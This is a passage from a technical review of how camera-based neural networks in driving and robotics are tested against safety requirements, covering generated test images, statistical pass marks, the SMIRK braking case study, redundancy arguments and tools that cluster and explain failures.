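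Another requirement is that the car must accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. About 11.3% of the tests failed. In all 30 failures the researchers examined, there was a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The training images for this requirement included vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, but the generator had apparently not learned the distance well enough to place vehicles that far away. A person would also struggle to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5 in such an image.

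The researchers then removed the training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and tuned the generator again. Only one test in 1,000 failed, and it too did not meet the precondition. Removing these images nearly eliminated the false alarms, but probably also eliminated many of the harder cases, in which the network has to decide whether a car ahead is far enough away.

Better images cannot fix the requirement's ten-metre threshold, which is cautious in a rule against accelerating but aggressive in a rule that demands it. At 50 km/h with a car 12 metres ahead, the gap is much smaller than the law allows, yet this requirement requires the network to accelerate. It would also fail a network that did not accelerate because a pedestrian was on the road. Engineers who weaken a law to get a testable rule have to check separately whether each threshold errs on the safe side.

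The postcondition for the animal photographs was permissive. A classifier could label a bird as any of 59 kinds of bird and still pass, so a failure meant a serious mistake. The three classifiers made 932 errors in total on insects. The errors that all three shared were mostly flower labels on images such as a moth sitting on a daisy. Whether such a label is a fault depends on how the classifier is used, because it may give only one label and the daisy is in the image. One classifier also labelled insects as ticks, which is much harder to excuse because ticks have eight legs and are not insects.

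### Estimating false alarms and false passes

A generated image that doesn't meet the precondition can cause a false alarm or a false pass. Suppose an image for the 10-metre rule shows an empty road. If the network accelerates, the test fails even though the network did nothing wrong. If it doesn't accelerate, the test passes without showing how the network behaves behind another car.

Mozumder and colleagues estimate false alarms by hand. For each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90%, several researchers independently inspected 30 failed tests. They judged all the images realistic and disagreed about the precondition in only 1.7% of the 300. The false-alarm rate is then

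(1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*),

where *m* is the share of the inspected failures that met the precondition and *p* is the share of all tests that passed. The rate was below 11.5% in every case.

The false-alarm rate is easy to misread because it is a share of all tests. For the green-light requirement, *m* was 0 and *p* was 0.887, which gives a false-alarm rate of 11.3%. A developer who has to investigate the failures needs 1 − *m*, the share of inspected failures that were false alarms, which was 100% in this case.

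The study did not inspect passed tests in the same way, so it gives no estimate of false passes. An example with invented numbers shows why false passes matter. Testers generate 1,000 images for the 10-metre rule, and 820 meet the precondition, which is about the average share for driving. The network wrongly accelerates on 10% of those 820, but the measured failure rate also depends on what it does on the other 180.

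| | Accelerates on half of the other 180 | Never accelerates on the other 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 82 | 82 |
| False alarms | 90 | 0 |
| Real passes | 738 | 738 |
| False passes | 90 | 180 |
| Measured failure rate | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| Failure rate when the precondition holds | 10% | 10% |

The same generator can therefore make the same network look worse or better than it is. Testers can correct this by inspecting random samples of both failed and passed tests. If *F* is the share of tests that failed, *P* the share that passed, and *a* and *b* the shares of each that meet the precondition, the corrected failure rate is

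*Fa* / (*Fa* + *Pb*).

In the first column, *F* is 0.172, *a* is 82/172, *P* is 0.828 and *b* is 738/828, which gives the correct 10%. The overall match rate of 82% is not enough for this calculation, because failed and passed tests can miss the precondition at very different rates.

### Recorded, staged, simulated or generated

Generated images are one of four main sources of test inputs. The table compares them for camera-based driving.

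| Source | Cost | Realism | Control | Certainty about the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Low for common situations, very high for rare ones | Highest | Testers can only search for what happened | Depends on human labels or a second sensor, such as lidar |
| Scenes staged on a test track | High for every scene | High, apart from dummy cars and pedestrians | Good for positions, poor for weather | High, because testers can measure distances |
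| Simulation | High to build, low per image | Limited by the gap between simulated and real sensors | Nearly complete | Highest, because the simulator stores every position |
| Image generator | An hour or so of tuning per precondition, then little | Can resemble real photographs | Good for visible features, poor for exact distances | Lowest, so people must check a sample |

For the 10-metre rule, simulation or a test track works better, since the right answer depends on a distance. Generators are more useful when the precondition depends on appearance, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair or with an umbrella, and an observer can easily see whether the image meets it. Recorded drives are still needed in both cases, because testers have no other way to confirm that a failure also occurs with the real camera. Testers can first look for failures using simulation and generators, then try to reproduce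 the important ones on a track or find them in recordings.

### Generators that search for failures

RBT4DNN samples images without regard to the answers of the model under test. Other generators use those answers to steer towards a failure. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents one called HyNeA, which first produces an image from random noise. It then repeatedly adjusts a small network attached to the image generator, aiming both to keep the new image close to the first one, pixel by pixel, and to make the model more confident in a chosen wrong answer. It stops when the model's answer changes. HyNeA needs no examples of earlier failures, but it does need access to the model's internal calculations.

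The study compares HyNeA with two earlier generators, Mimicry and GIFTbench, on three ImageNet classifiers.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs per test | 17 to 25 | About 2,500 | 282 to 700 |
| Seconds per test | 64 to 98 | 109 to 121 | 190 to 213 |
| Tests that changed the model's answer | 100% | 82% to 95% | 100% |
| Tests that ended in an unintended class | 0% | 12% to 52% | 75% to 84% |
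| Images in which people still saw the original object | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism as rated by people, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

HyNeA also changed the detections of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on every generated road scene. It took about 6 model runs and 113 seconds per test. GIFTbench took 232 runs and 175 seconds, and changed 72% of the detections.

HyNeA keeps altering an image until the model fails, so its 100% success rate reflects the search and doesn't measure how often the model would fail in use. RBT4DNN's failure rates are closer to the measure needed for a requirement, because they come from random samples of images for a stated precondition.

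The human ratings matter more for judging the tests. In about one HyNeA image in five, people did not confirm that the original object was still there, so the model's changed answer may have been correct. This evidence is thin, because twenty people rated 20 HyNeA images and only 4 from GIFTbench, and their agreement was only fair. Nobody rated the road scenes, which are the images closest to a safety application.

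HyNeA can also discard the failures that matter most. For objects and road scenes, Weissl and colleagues keep the first image only if the model under test recognises the intended object in it. This removes bad images, but also good images of objects the model misses outright. It would be better to have a person or a second model check whether the first image is valid.

Automatic checks are a poor substitute for human review of generated test images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a classifier's confidence and similarity measures to screen images from Mimicry, then showed the images that passed to human reviewers. The reviewers accepted only 11 of 25 handwritten digits, 52% to 68% of small colour photographs (depending on the settings), and 88% to 100% of clothing images.

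The setting they varied is called truncation. The generator represents each image as a list of numbers *w*, and truncation moves that list towards the average *w̄*:

*w′* = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*).

Setting *ψ* = 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. At *ψ* = 0.6, reviewers accepted 20 of the 25 digits instead of 11, but the diversity score of the accepted ones fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Testers who want unusual digits therefore get more invalid ones and spend more time checking. The study also reports a "fault rate" of 2.18% for digits without truncation. This is the 11 accepted failures divided by 504 starting points, so it measures how productive the search was, not how often the classifier fails.

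### Judging outputs when nobody knows the exact answer

The 10-metre rule works without an exact answer because it only limits the acceleration. Sometimes testers can't state even a limit for a single image, but they can state how the answers to two related images should compare, which is called a metamorphic relation. The invariants that Salay and Czarnecki propose, such as an unchanged answer after a one-pixel shift, are the simplest kind. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies such a relation to image search. If an altered query image still shows the same kind of object, the top results should still belong to the same category.

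Other relations require the output to change in a certain way. If testers mirror an image from TaxiNet's camera, the estimated distance from the centre line should change sign. If they insert a car close in front of the test car, the network's acceleration should not increase. Unlike an invariance test, the mirror test catches a model that always gives the same non-zero distance.

Metamorphic relations are especially useful where labels are hard to obtain. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies them to underwater robots, for which few labelled images exist. Combining a few small changes to an image often made the models answer incorrectly, and a guided search for such combinations found more failures than random selection did.

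Testers still have to decide how large a change can be before a different answer becomes reasonable. A detector should tolerate some frost on the lens, but it can't be expected to work when frost hides the road. Brower-Sinning and colleagues test their flower model with three levels of blur but do not explain how to set the maximum. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the maximum by experiment, on the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

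They measure the size of a change with a score from 0 to 1. The score is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus the visual information fidelity, an established estimate of how much of the original image's quality remains. The score depends on the resulting image, not the software setting, so it can account for cases such as added brightness, which improves a dark image but degrades a bright one.

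About 2,000 people looked at images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each of eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image, or 80,000 answers in total. They estimated the score at which people's performance dropped significantly. The table gives two limits for each change, one for how often people answered correctly and one for how often they gave the same answer as for the original.

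| Change to the image | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each limit leads to a requirement. Correctness preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on images altered up to the first limit as on the originals, which testers need labels to check. Prediction preservation requires the model to keep its original answer as often for changes up to the second limit as for barely visible ones. Testers can check this on unlabelled recordings from a car, since it only involves comparing the model's own answers.

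People tolerate severe image changes that often cause models to fail. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found that the gap in robustness between people and neural networks is larger than earlier tests had shown, especially for blur. It also found that testing only part of the severity range can bias the results. Testers should also score each severity level as a separate slice.

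Hu and colleagues set a strict pass condition, which requires the upper confidence limit for a model's drop in accuracy to be zero or less. ResNet50, a common image classifier, failed because it was 0.45 percentage points less accurate on noisy images than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61 points. With that standard error, a model would have to score a full percentage point better on the noisy images to pass. The blur test that Brower-Sinning and colleagues use is too lenient, because a model passes unless a statistical test finds a significant difference. With few enough images, almost any model would pass. Testers can avoid both problems by stating in advance how large a drop they will accept, for example 2 points, and requiring the upper confidence limit to stay below it.

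The human limits also apply only to the task and the type of images in the experiment. On a set of smaller, less detailed images, the frost limit for correct answers was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues argue that repeating the experiment takes little effort, since the 5,000 answers for one kind of change require 1,000 seconds of viewing time. That figure excludes the time people need to answer and the work of recruiting and screening them, but the total effort is still far less than labelling a training set.

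Human recognition is also an incomplete measure of safety, because people in the experiment only had to recognise a car. A braking system also has to judge the car's distance, and much less blur may be enough to affect that judgement. The method also alters single images, so it leaves out hazards that develop over time. Frost on a real lens stays for the whole drive, so testers should apply the same frost to every frame of a recorded sequence and measure how long the resulting errors last.

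## Setting pass marks and deciding how many tests are enough

The lane detector in the lane-centring case needs a recall above 0.910. If testers show it ten lane markings and it finds them all, its measured recall is 1.0. But a detector with a true recall of 0.80 would also find all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). A pass mark must therefore specify a number of tests and a confidence level as well as a threshold.

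### The zero-failure rule

The simplest plan accepts a detector only if it makes no errors in *n* tests. If the tests are independent and the detector succeeds in each with probability *p*, it passes all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. Testers set *p* to the required success rate and choose *n* so that a detector at exactly that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

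The inequality changes direction because ln(*p*) is negative. Here, 95% confidence means that a detector that falls short of the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing. A detector that passed is not necessarily 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how many poor detectors developers submit.

At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is *e*^(−λ*T*), so *T* must be at least 3/λ. The table applies both formulas to the requirements that Shahbeigi and colleagues set.

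| Requirement | Calculation | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 0.910 | ln(0.05) / ln(0.910) = 31.8 | 32 lane markings |
| Precision above 0.995 | ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6 | 598 detections |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour | 3.0 / 10⁻⁸ | About 300 million hours |

The first two take about an afternoon once the labelled images exist. The third would take one car 34,000 years of continuous driving, or 1,000 cars 34 years, and any software change during that time would restart the count.

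### Allowing some failures

If testers accept up to *k* failures, they need the smallest *n* for which a detector at exactly the required rate would have *k* or fewer failures at most 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *p*)ⁱ *p*ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed over *i* = 0 to *k*.

| Failures allowed | Recall above 0.910 | Precision above 0.995 | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 598 | 300 million hours |
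| 1 | 51 | 947 | 474 million hours |
| 2 | 68 | 1,258 | 630 million hours |
| 5 | 115 | 2,100 | 1.05 billion hours |

The larger plans need more test markings, but a good detector is more likely to pass them. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 comfortably meets the requirement, yet it has only a 19% chance of finding all 32 markings out of 32, compared with a 48% chance of missing at most 5 out of 115. Developers who want to be reasonably sure of passing need either a detector well above the threshold or a much larger test.

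Testers have to choose a plan before they start. If they aim for 32 tests, see one miss and then extend the run to 51, a detector with a recall of exactly 0.910 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

Pai uses a different formula for the network that detects No Entry signs. It limits the difference between the measured error rate and the true one to a tolerance ε, except with a small probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data, then requires

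*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the adopted miss rate of 0.1 and the highest permitted rate of 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent samples, which Pai acknowledges is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 for a true miss rate of 10%.

### Why a video frame is not one test

All these formulas assume independent tests, and consecutive video frames are close to being copies of each other. A common correction divides the number of frames *N* by a factor that depends on how many frames come from each recording (*m*) and how strongly errors within a recording are correlated (ρ):

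effective number of tests = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose testers have 1,000 frames, 100 from each of 10 drives. With ρ = 0, these count as 1,000 independent tests. With ρ = 0.1 they count as 92, and with ρ = 0.5 as only 20, too few even for the recall requirement. If all frames in a drive succeed or fail together (ρ = 1), they count as 10.

The simplest solution is to count whole encounters. To confirm Pai's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign, testers would need 14,978 failure-free approaches to signs, or about 7,500 average flights. This tests the safety requirement itself, and it doesn't matter how errors cluster within an approach. But repeated approaches to the same sign in the same light would still be correlated, so the signs and conditions have to vary.

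Testers who want to keep scores per frame can at least calculate realistic error margins. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a study of robots that stop for pedestrians, uses a time-block bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random blocks of consecutive frames, recalculates the score each time, and takes the range that contains 95% of the results. Drawing single frames instead would break up runs of errors and make the range too narrow, so the blocks must be longer than a typical run.

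### Pass marks for slices and for the expected mix

Each slice that matters for safety needs its own pass mark and sample. With eight slices and the zero-failure rule, testing the recall requirement takes 8 × 32 = 256 markings.

This plan would reject most good detectors. One with a recall of 0.99 in every slice has only an 8% chance of completing all 256 tests without a miss. If testers use 68 markings per slice (288 more in total) and allow two misses in each, the same detector has a 78% chance of passing all eight slices. A detector that falls short in any slice still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

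An average over equal slices is misleading, so testers also reweight the results to the expected mix of conditions, which software engineers call the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its reliability estimates on such a profile. The example below uses invented results for 500 pedestrians per slice.

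| Slice | Misses out of 500 | Miss rate | Share of encounters in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2 | 0.4% | 72% | 0.29% |
| Day, rain | 5 | 1% | 8% | 0.08% |
| Night, dry | 15 | 3% | 18% | 0.54% |
| Night, rain | 50 | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Total | 72 out of 2,000 | 3.6% unweighted | 100% | 1.1% weighted |

The weighted miss rate of 1.1% is the better estimate of how often the detector will miss someone. It would easily meet a limit of 9%, but the miss rate on the night-rain slice would not, so an acceptance rule needs both figures.

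The standard error of the weighted rate is 0.25 percentage points, and two thirds of its variance comes from the day-dry slice because that slice has so much weight. More day-dry tests would make the weighted rate more precise, but more tests at night in rain would give more information about the worst hazard.

### Reused test sets and wrong labels

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), warns that evaluating several models on the same test set invalidates the performance guarantees unless developers control it carefully. In the 32-marking test, for example, if developers submit 20 models that each have a recall of exactly 0.910, and the models' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

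Testers can compensate by dividing the 5% by the number of planned attempts. For 20 attempts, each model must pass at the 0.25% level, which takes only 64 markings instead of 32. This works only if developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. Once they look at the missed markings and train on similar ones, the test set has become training material, and testers need a new one.

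Label errors matter most when the pass mark is strict. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector has only a 0.2% chance of being marked correct on 598 tests in a row. Testers should therefore re-examine the label for every failure. As with generated images, they should also check a random sample of passes, because if the annotator and the detector both overlooked a pedestrian behind a van, the test will not record a miss.

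### SMIRK: a complete set of results

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the requirements, data and results for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Radar first detects an object on a collision course less than four seconds away. A camera-based detector, YOLOv5, then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage" can overrule the detector if the image differs too much from the training data. It measures this difference with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly.

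The system-level safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The system can violate this by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They set six numeric requirements on the pedestrian recognition component, and four more requiring it to work across the whole ODD and for upright pedestrians of any pose, size and appearance.

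A separate team ran the final test on 208,884 images of people and shapes that had not been used in training. The table gives the results for the first four numeric requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
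| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of 5 frames with 2 or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component met the other two easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. Its slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, which is about 19 images a second, and the requirement was 10.

Neither version of the component meets all six requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the component does. The fourth requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain at most one miss, but their results table allows 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. With the 1% limit, the detector alone fails the third requirement and the detector with the cage fails the fourth. The fourth is also the only requirement that limits how long errors last.

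The slices show where the extra misses come from. Borg and colleagues separately scored near and distant pedestrians, running and walking ones, men, women, children, and people partly outside the picture. They examined the slice for children, which they considered the most troublesome, and found that most of its errors lay beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. But the cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were in the slice for men.

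The only figure in that slice is a construction worker. The three human figures in the test walked through the same scenarios, so about a third of the 86,856 pedestrian images within 50 metres should show him. The cage therefore made the system miss him in roughly 9% of his images at that range, above the 7% limit. The average is only 3.2% because the system rarely missed the other two figures. With the cage, the system also missed 22% of people partly outside the picture. They make up only 1,031 images, and Borg and colleagues record them as a known weakness.

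The large number of images is also weaker evidence than it seems. The images come from 1,888 scripted runs with a stationary camera, three human figures and two geometric shapes. The sample size for testing whether SMIRK recognises people of any appearance is therefore three. Even if all three had passed, the zero-failure rule would show only that the detector works for at least 37% of figures (0.05^(1/3) = 0.37).

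False positives also need care, because a detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area. In one example, the label's box was far too large, probably because of a single stray pixel, so a good detection counted as a false positive. With the cage on, most of the remaining false positives were distant children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

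The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen by pairwise testing from 2,430 combinations. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two crashes, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which left almost no time to slow down. In the other, braking cut the speed from 11 to 3 m/s. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK never braked for a shape, and repeat runs with small random changes also passed. Even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios were a random sample, braking at the first opportunity in all of them would support only a success rate above 88.7% for that behaviour.

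Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its small ODD, and they stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The published detail supports their claim to have demonstrated a method, but the results show a need for a retrained safety cage and a test with many more human figures.

### Estimating rare failures

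Simulation can estimate much lower failure rates than random testing, because testers can choose the conditions. In importance sampling, they make dangerous conditions more common than in real life and then correct for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the real probability of condition *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all failed tests.

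Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian lit from behind by a low sun, and the detector fails in 20% of those encounters and in no others. The true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Testers run 1,000 simulations, put the low sun in half of them, and see about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Random sampling would need more than 5 million simulations for the same precision.

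The reduction in simulations depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the detector also fails in one ordinary encounter in 10,000, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but the 500 ordinary simulations have a 95% chance of showing no failures. The testers would report 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a small error margin, which is a sixth of the true rate. They also need a simulator that reproduces how glare affects the camera, and the real frequency of low sun, because any error in that frequency carries over to the result.

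Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Testers might estimate how often the car comes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, then how often such runs continue to within 2 metres, then how often those end in a collision. If each probability is 0.1, the product is 0.001, and six such steps give one in a million. Splitting works when crashes develop gradually through near misses, but it works badly if the detector suddenly loses a pedestrian in a run that looked safe until then.

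### Redundancy and the gap to system-level rates

A million independent images without an error would support a miss rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image, and a camera running at 100 frames a second produces 360,000 images an hour. Component tests alone therefore can't show a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Engineers try to close the gap with redundancy, a second way for the system to detect the same hazard.

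If two detectors each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Testers need only about 30,000 failure-free hours for each detector instead of 300 million for the pair. With a correlation of ρ between the failures, however, the probability becomes

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the target. To keep the benefit, engineers must show that the correlation is around 10⁻⁴ or less.

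*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates how much data this would take. The standard error of a measured correlation is about 1/√*N*, so bringing the error margin down to 10⁻⁴ takes roughly 2.7/10⁻⁸, or 270 million, pairs of observations. Testing the pair directly would take almost the same number. Redundancy reduces testing only if engineers can argue for independence on other grounds, such as sensors that work on different physical principles.

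Using different types of sensor makes shared failures less likely, but the same weather can still affect them all. Suppose dense fog makes up 0.1% of driving hours, and a camera system and a lidar system each fail in 5% of those hours. Fog adds only 5 × 10⁻⁵ to each system's failure rate, which is within its budget of 10⁻⁴. But even if the two fail independently in fog, they fail together with a probability of 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 250 times the target. Two networks trained on the same data can share a cause of failure that is harder to spot, such as a lack of wheelchair users in the training images.

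Redundancy can also reduce one hazard while increasing another. If a car brakes when either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes for the false alarms of both. SMIRK does the opposite and brakes only when its detector and safety cage agree. Within 80 metres, this reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

The second safeguard may be a person. Testers can realistically check the budget for Pai's sign detector only because the pilots are also watching. That argument weakens if they come to rely on the warning and look less carefully.

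Engineers can get more from redundancy by calculating it separately for each condition, as they do with slices. They can also test both detectors on the same difficult recordings to look for joint failures. In the fog example, they could exclude dense fog from the ODD. Each detector's remaining failure rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the pair's would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ if the detectors had no other shared cause of failure. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise dense fog and stop driving in it.

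## Explaining failures to find further test cases

A failed test shows engineers which image the model got wrong, but not why. For example, when SMIRK's safety cage wrongly rejected a pedestrian, it was usually the same male construction worker, but his work clothes may have mattered more than his sex. Until engineers can identify the condition that failing images share, they can't test it deliberately or estimate how often it will occur in use. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces its outputs, offers several ways to find that condition.

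### Grouping failures by heatmap

A group around the software engineer Lionel Briand has worked on this problem since 2020 with IEE, a maker of car sensors. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's first tool, HUDD. For each failing image, HUDD works backwards from the output and calculates how much each neuron in an inner layer contributed to it. The resulting table of scores is called a heatmap. HUDD puts images with similar heatmaps in the same cluster, on the assumption that they fail for the same reason. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and tries to name what they have in common.

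A network that estimates where a driver is looking failed on 5,371 test images, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. An engineer who inspects five images per cluster looks at only 80, or 1.5% of the failures.

To check the clusters, the researchers used simulated images and listed in advance the settings likely to cause failures, such as a head turned fully to one side. Across three networks, 36 of 46 clusters matched a listed setting. Several of the others had a visible cause that was missing from the list. In two clusters of head images, for example, the faces showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images.

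Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of clustering failures. They added failures with known causes, such as blur, darkness or an unfamiliar object, and checked whether each cause got its own cluster. Clustering by heatmap worked poorly when the cause affected the whole image. A blurred face with a shadow on the mouth and one with a shadow on the eyes produce different heatmaps, so they end up in different clusters even though blur caused both failures.

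The recommended method does not use the tested network's internals. It describes each image with a general-purpose image network and clusters the descriptions. On average, 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause of failure, and 96.7% of the causes the researchers had added got a cluster. Finding out which images fail therefore does not always require knowing which neurons mattered, although a heatmap method produced the purest clusters for failures the researchers had not added.

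### Describing a cluster with a simulator

An engineer can still misread a cluster, for instance by noticing the turned heads but not the angle of the light. SEDE, which Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, present, writes the description automatically. For each HUDD cluster, it searches a simulator's settings three times:

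1. It looks for varied images whose heatmaps place them in the cluster.
2. Close to each of these, it looks for an image on which the network fails.
3. Close to each failing image, it looks for one on which the network succeeds.

A program then learns a rule, such as "head turned more than 50 degrees", that separates the failing settings from the passing ones. The passing images keep coincidences out of the rule. If the simulator happened to give every failing face blue eyes, the passing faces next to them would probably have blue eyes too, and the program would ignore eye colour.

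SEDE could reproduce 27 of 31 clusters, but it found no failing images for one of those 27, possibly because the people in the original photographs wore jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. For 25 of the remaining 26 clusters, the network was significantly less accurate on new images that followed the cluster's rule than on random ones. One head-pose network was right on 87% of random simulated images but only 6% of those that followed the rule it did worst on.

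Retraining on such images raised another head-pose network's accuracy on real photographs from 51.0% to 69.7%, while retraining on images chosen by HUDD raised it to 60.7%. The comparison is fair, but the gain is probably overstated, because all 500 test photographs show the same person, and the researchers retrained the network three times and kept the version that scored best on those photographs.

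### SeFaR: editing one feature at a time

SEDE needs a simulator with a setting for every relevant feature. Mozumder, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, replace the simulator with an image editor that follows written instructions. Their tool, SeFaR, starts from images that satisfy a requirement's precondition and on which the network gives an acceptable output. It then changes features that should make no difference. With *F* for the network and *g* for an edit, the test is:

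if *g*(*I*) still satisfies the precondition, then (*g*(*I*), *F*(*g*(*I*))) must satisfy the postcondition.

This is less strict than an invariant because it allows the network to brake harder or more gently when the car ahead is repainted, as long as the network does not accelerate.

Engineers first arrange the features in trees. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, type branches into truck, bus and saloon, and colour into black, green and blue. A branch can also have a blank for features that nobody has listed. The engineers must leave out any feature that the precondition mentions. If a rule concerns stopped school buses, for example, turning the bus into a saloon would make the test meaningless. SeFaR then works in rounds:

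1. It picks a feature, beginning with the broadest, and instructs the editor to change only that.
2. It runs the network on the edited images and keeps those that violate the postcondition.
3. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, compares each failing image with its original and lists the differences. It checks the features in the tree and, where the tree has a blank, names others.
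4. A clustering program groups descriptions that mean the same thing, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and the largest clusters become candidate conditions.
5. The next round edits the original images for each candidate separately. SeFaR drops features that cause no failures and looks more closely at those that do.

In the driving case, the first round changed the whole vehicle in front. The failures suggested that its colour and type mattered, and later rounds narrowed these down to trucks and to the colours green, blue and teal, although teal was not in the engineers' tree.

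Mozumder and colleagues tested seven driving requirements on simulated images, two requirements on a NASA campus rover that must recognise traffic cones and pedestrians, and one on a network that finds big rocks in photographs from Mars. For each requirement, they edited each of 100 starting images 10 times per feature, which gives 1,000 tests per feature. The table shows some of the results.

| Requirement | Edit | Tests failed |
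|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate with a vehicle within 10 m ahead | Vehicle painted green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle painted blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle replaced by a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle replaced by a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road ahead is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
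| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Some of the rover's failures involved cones in the shadow of trees. As in some of the driving cases, changing several background features together caused more failures than changing one.

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes make the network more vulnerable, but the figures support this only weakly. If lighting and the pole caused failures independently, 48% of the tests with both would fail, which is close to the measured 51.3%. A green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle of any type. The steering results also need checking before they are treated as hazards, because a very slight leftward angle may be enough to fail the rule.

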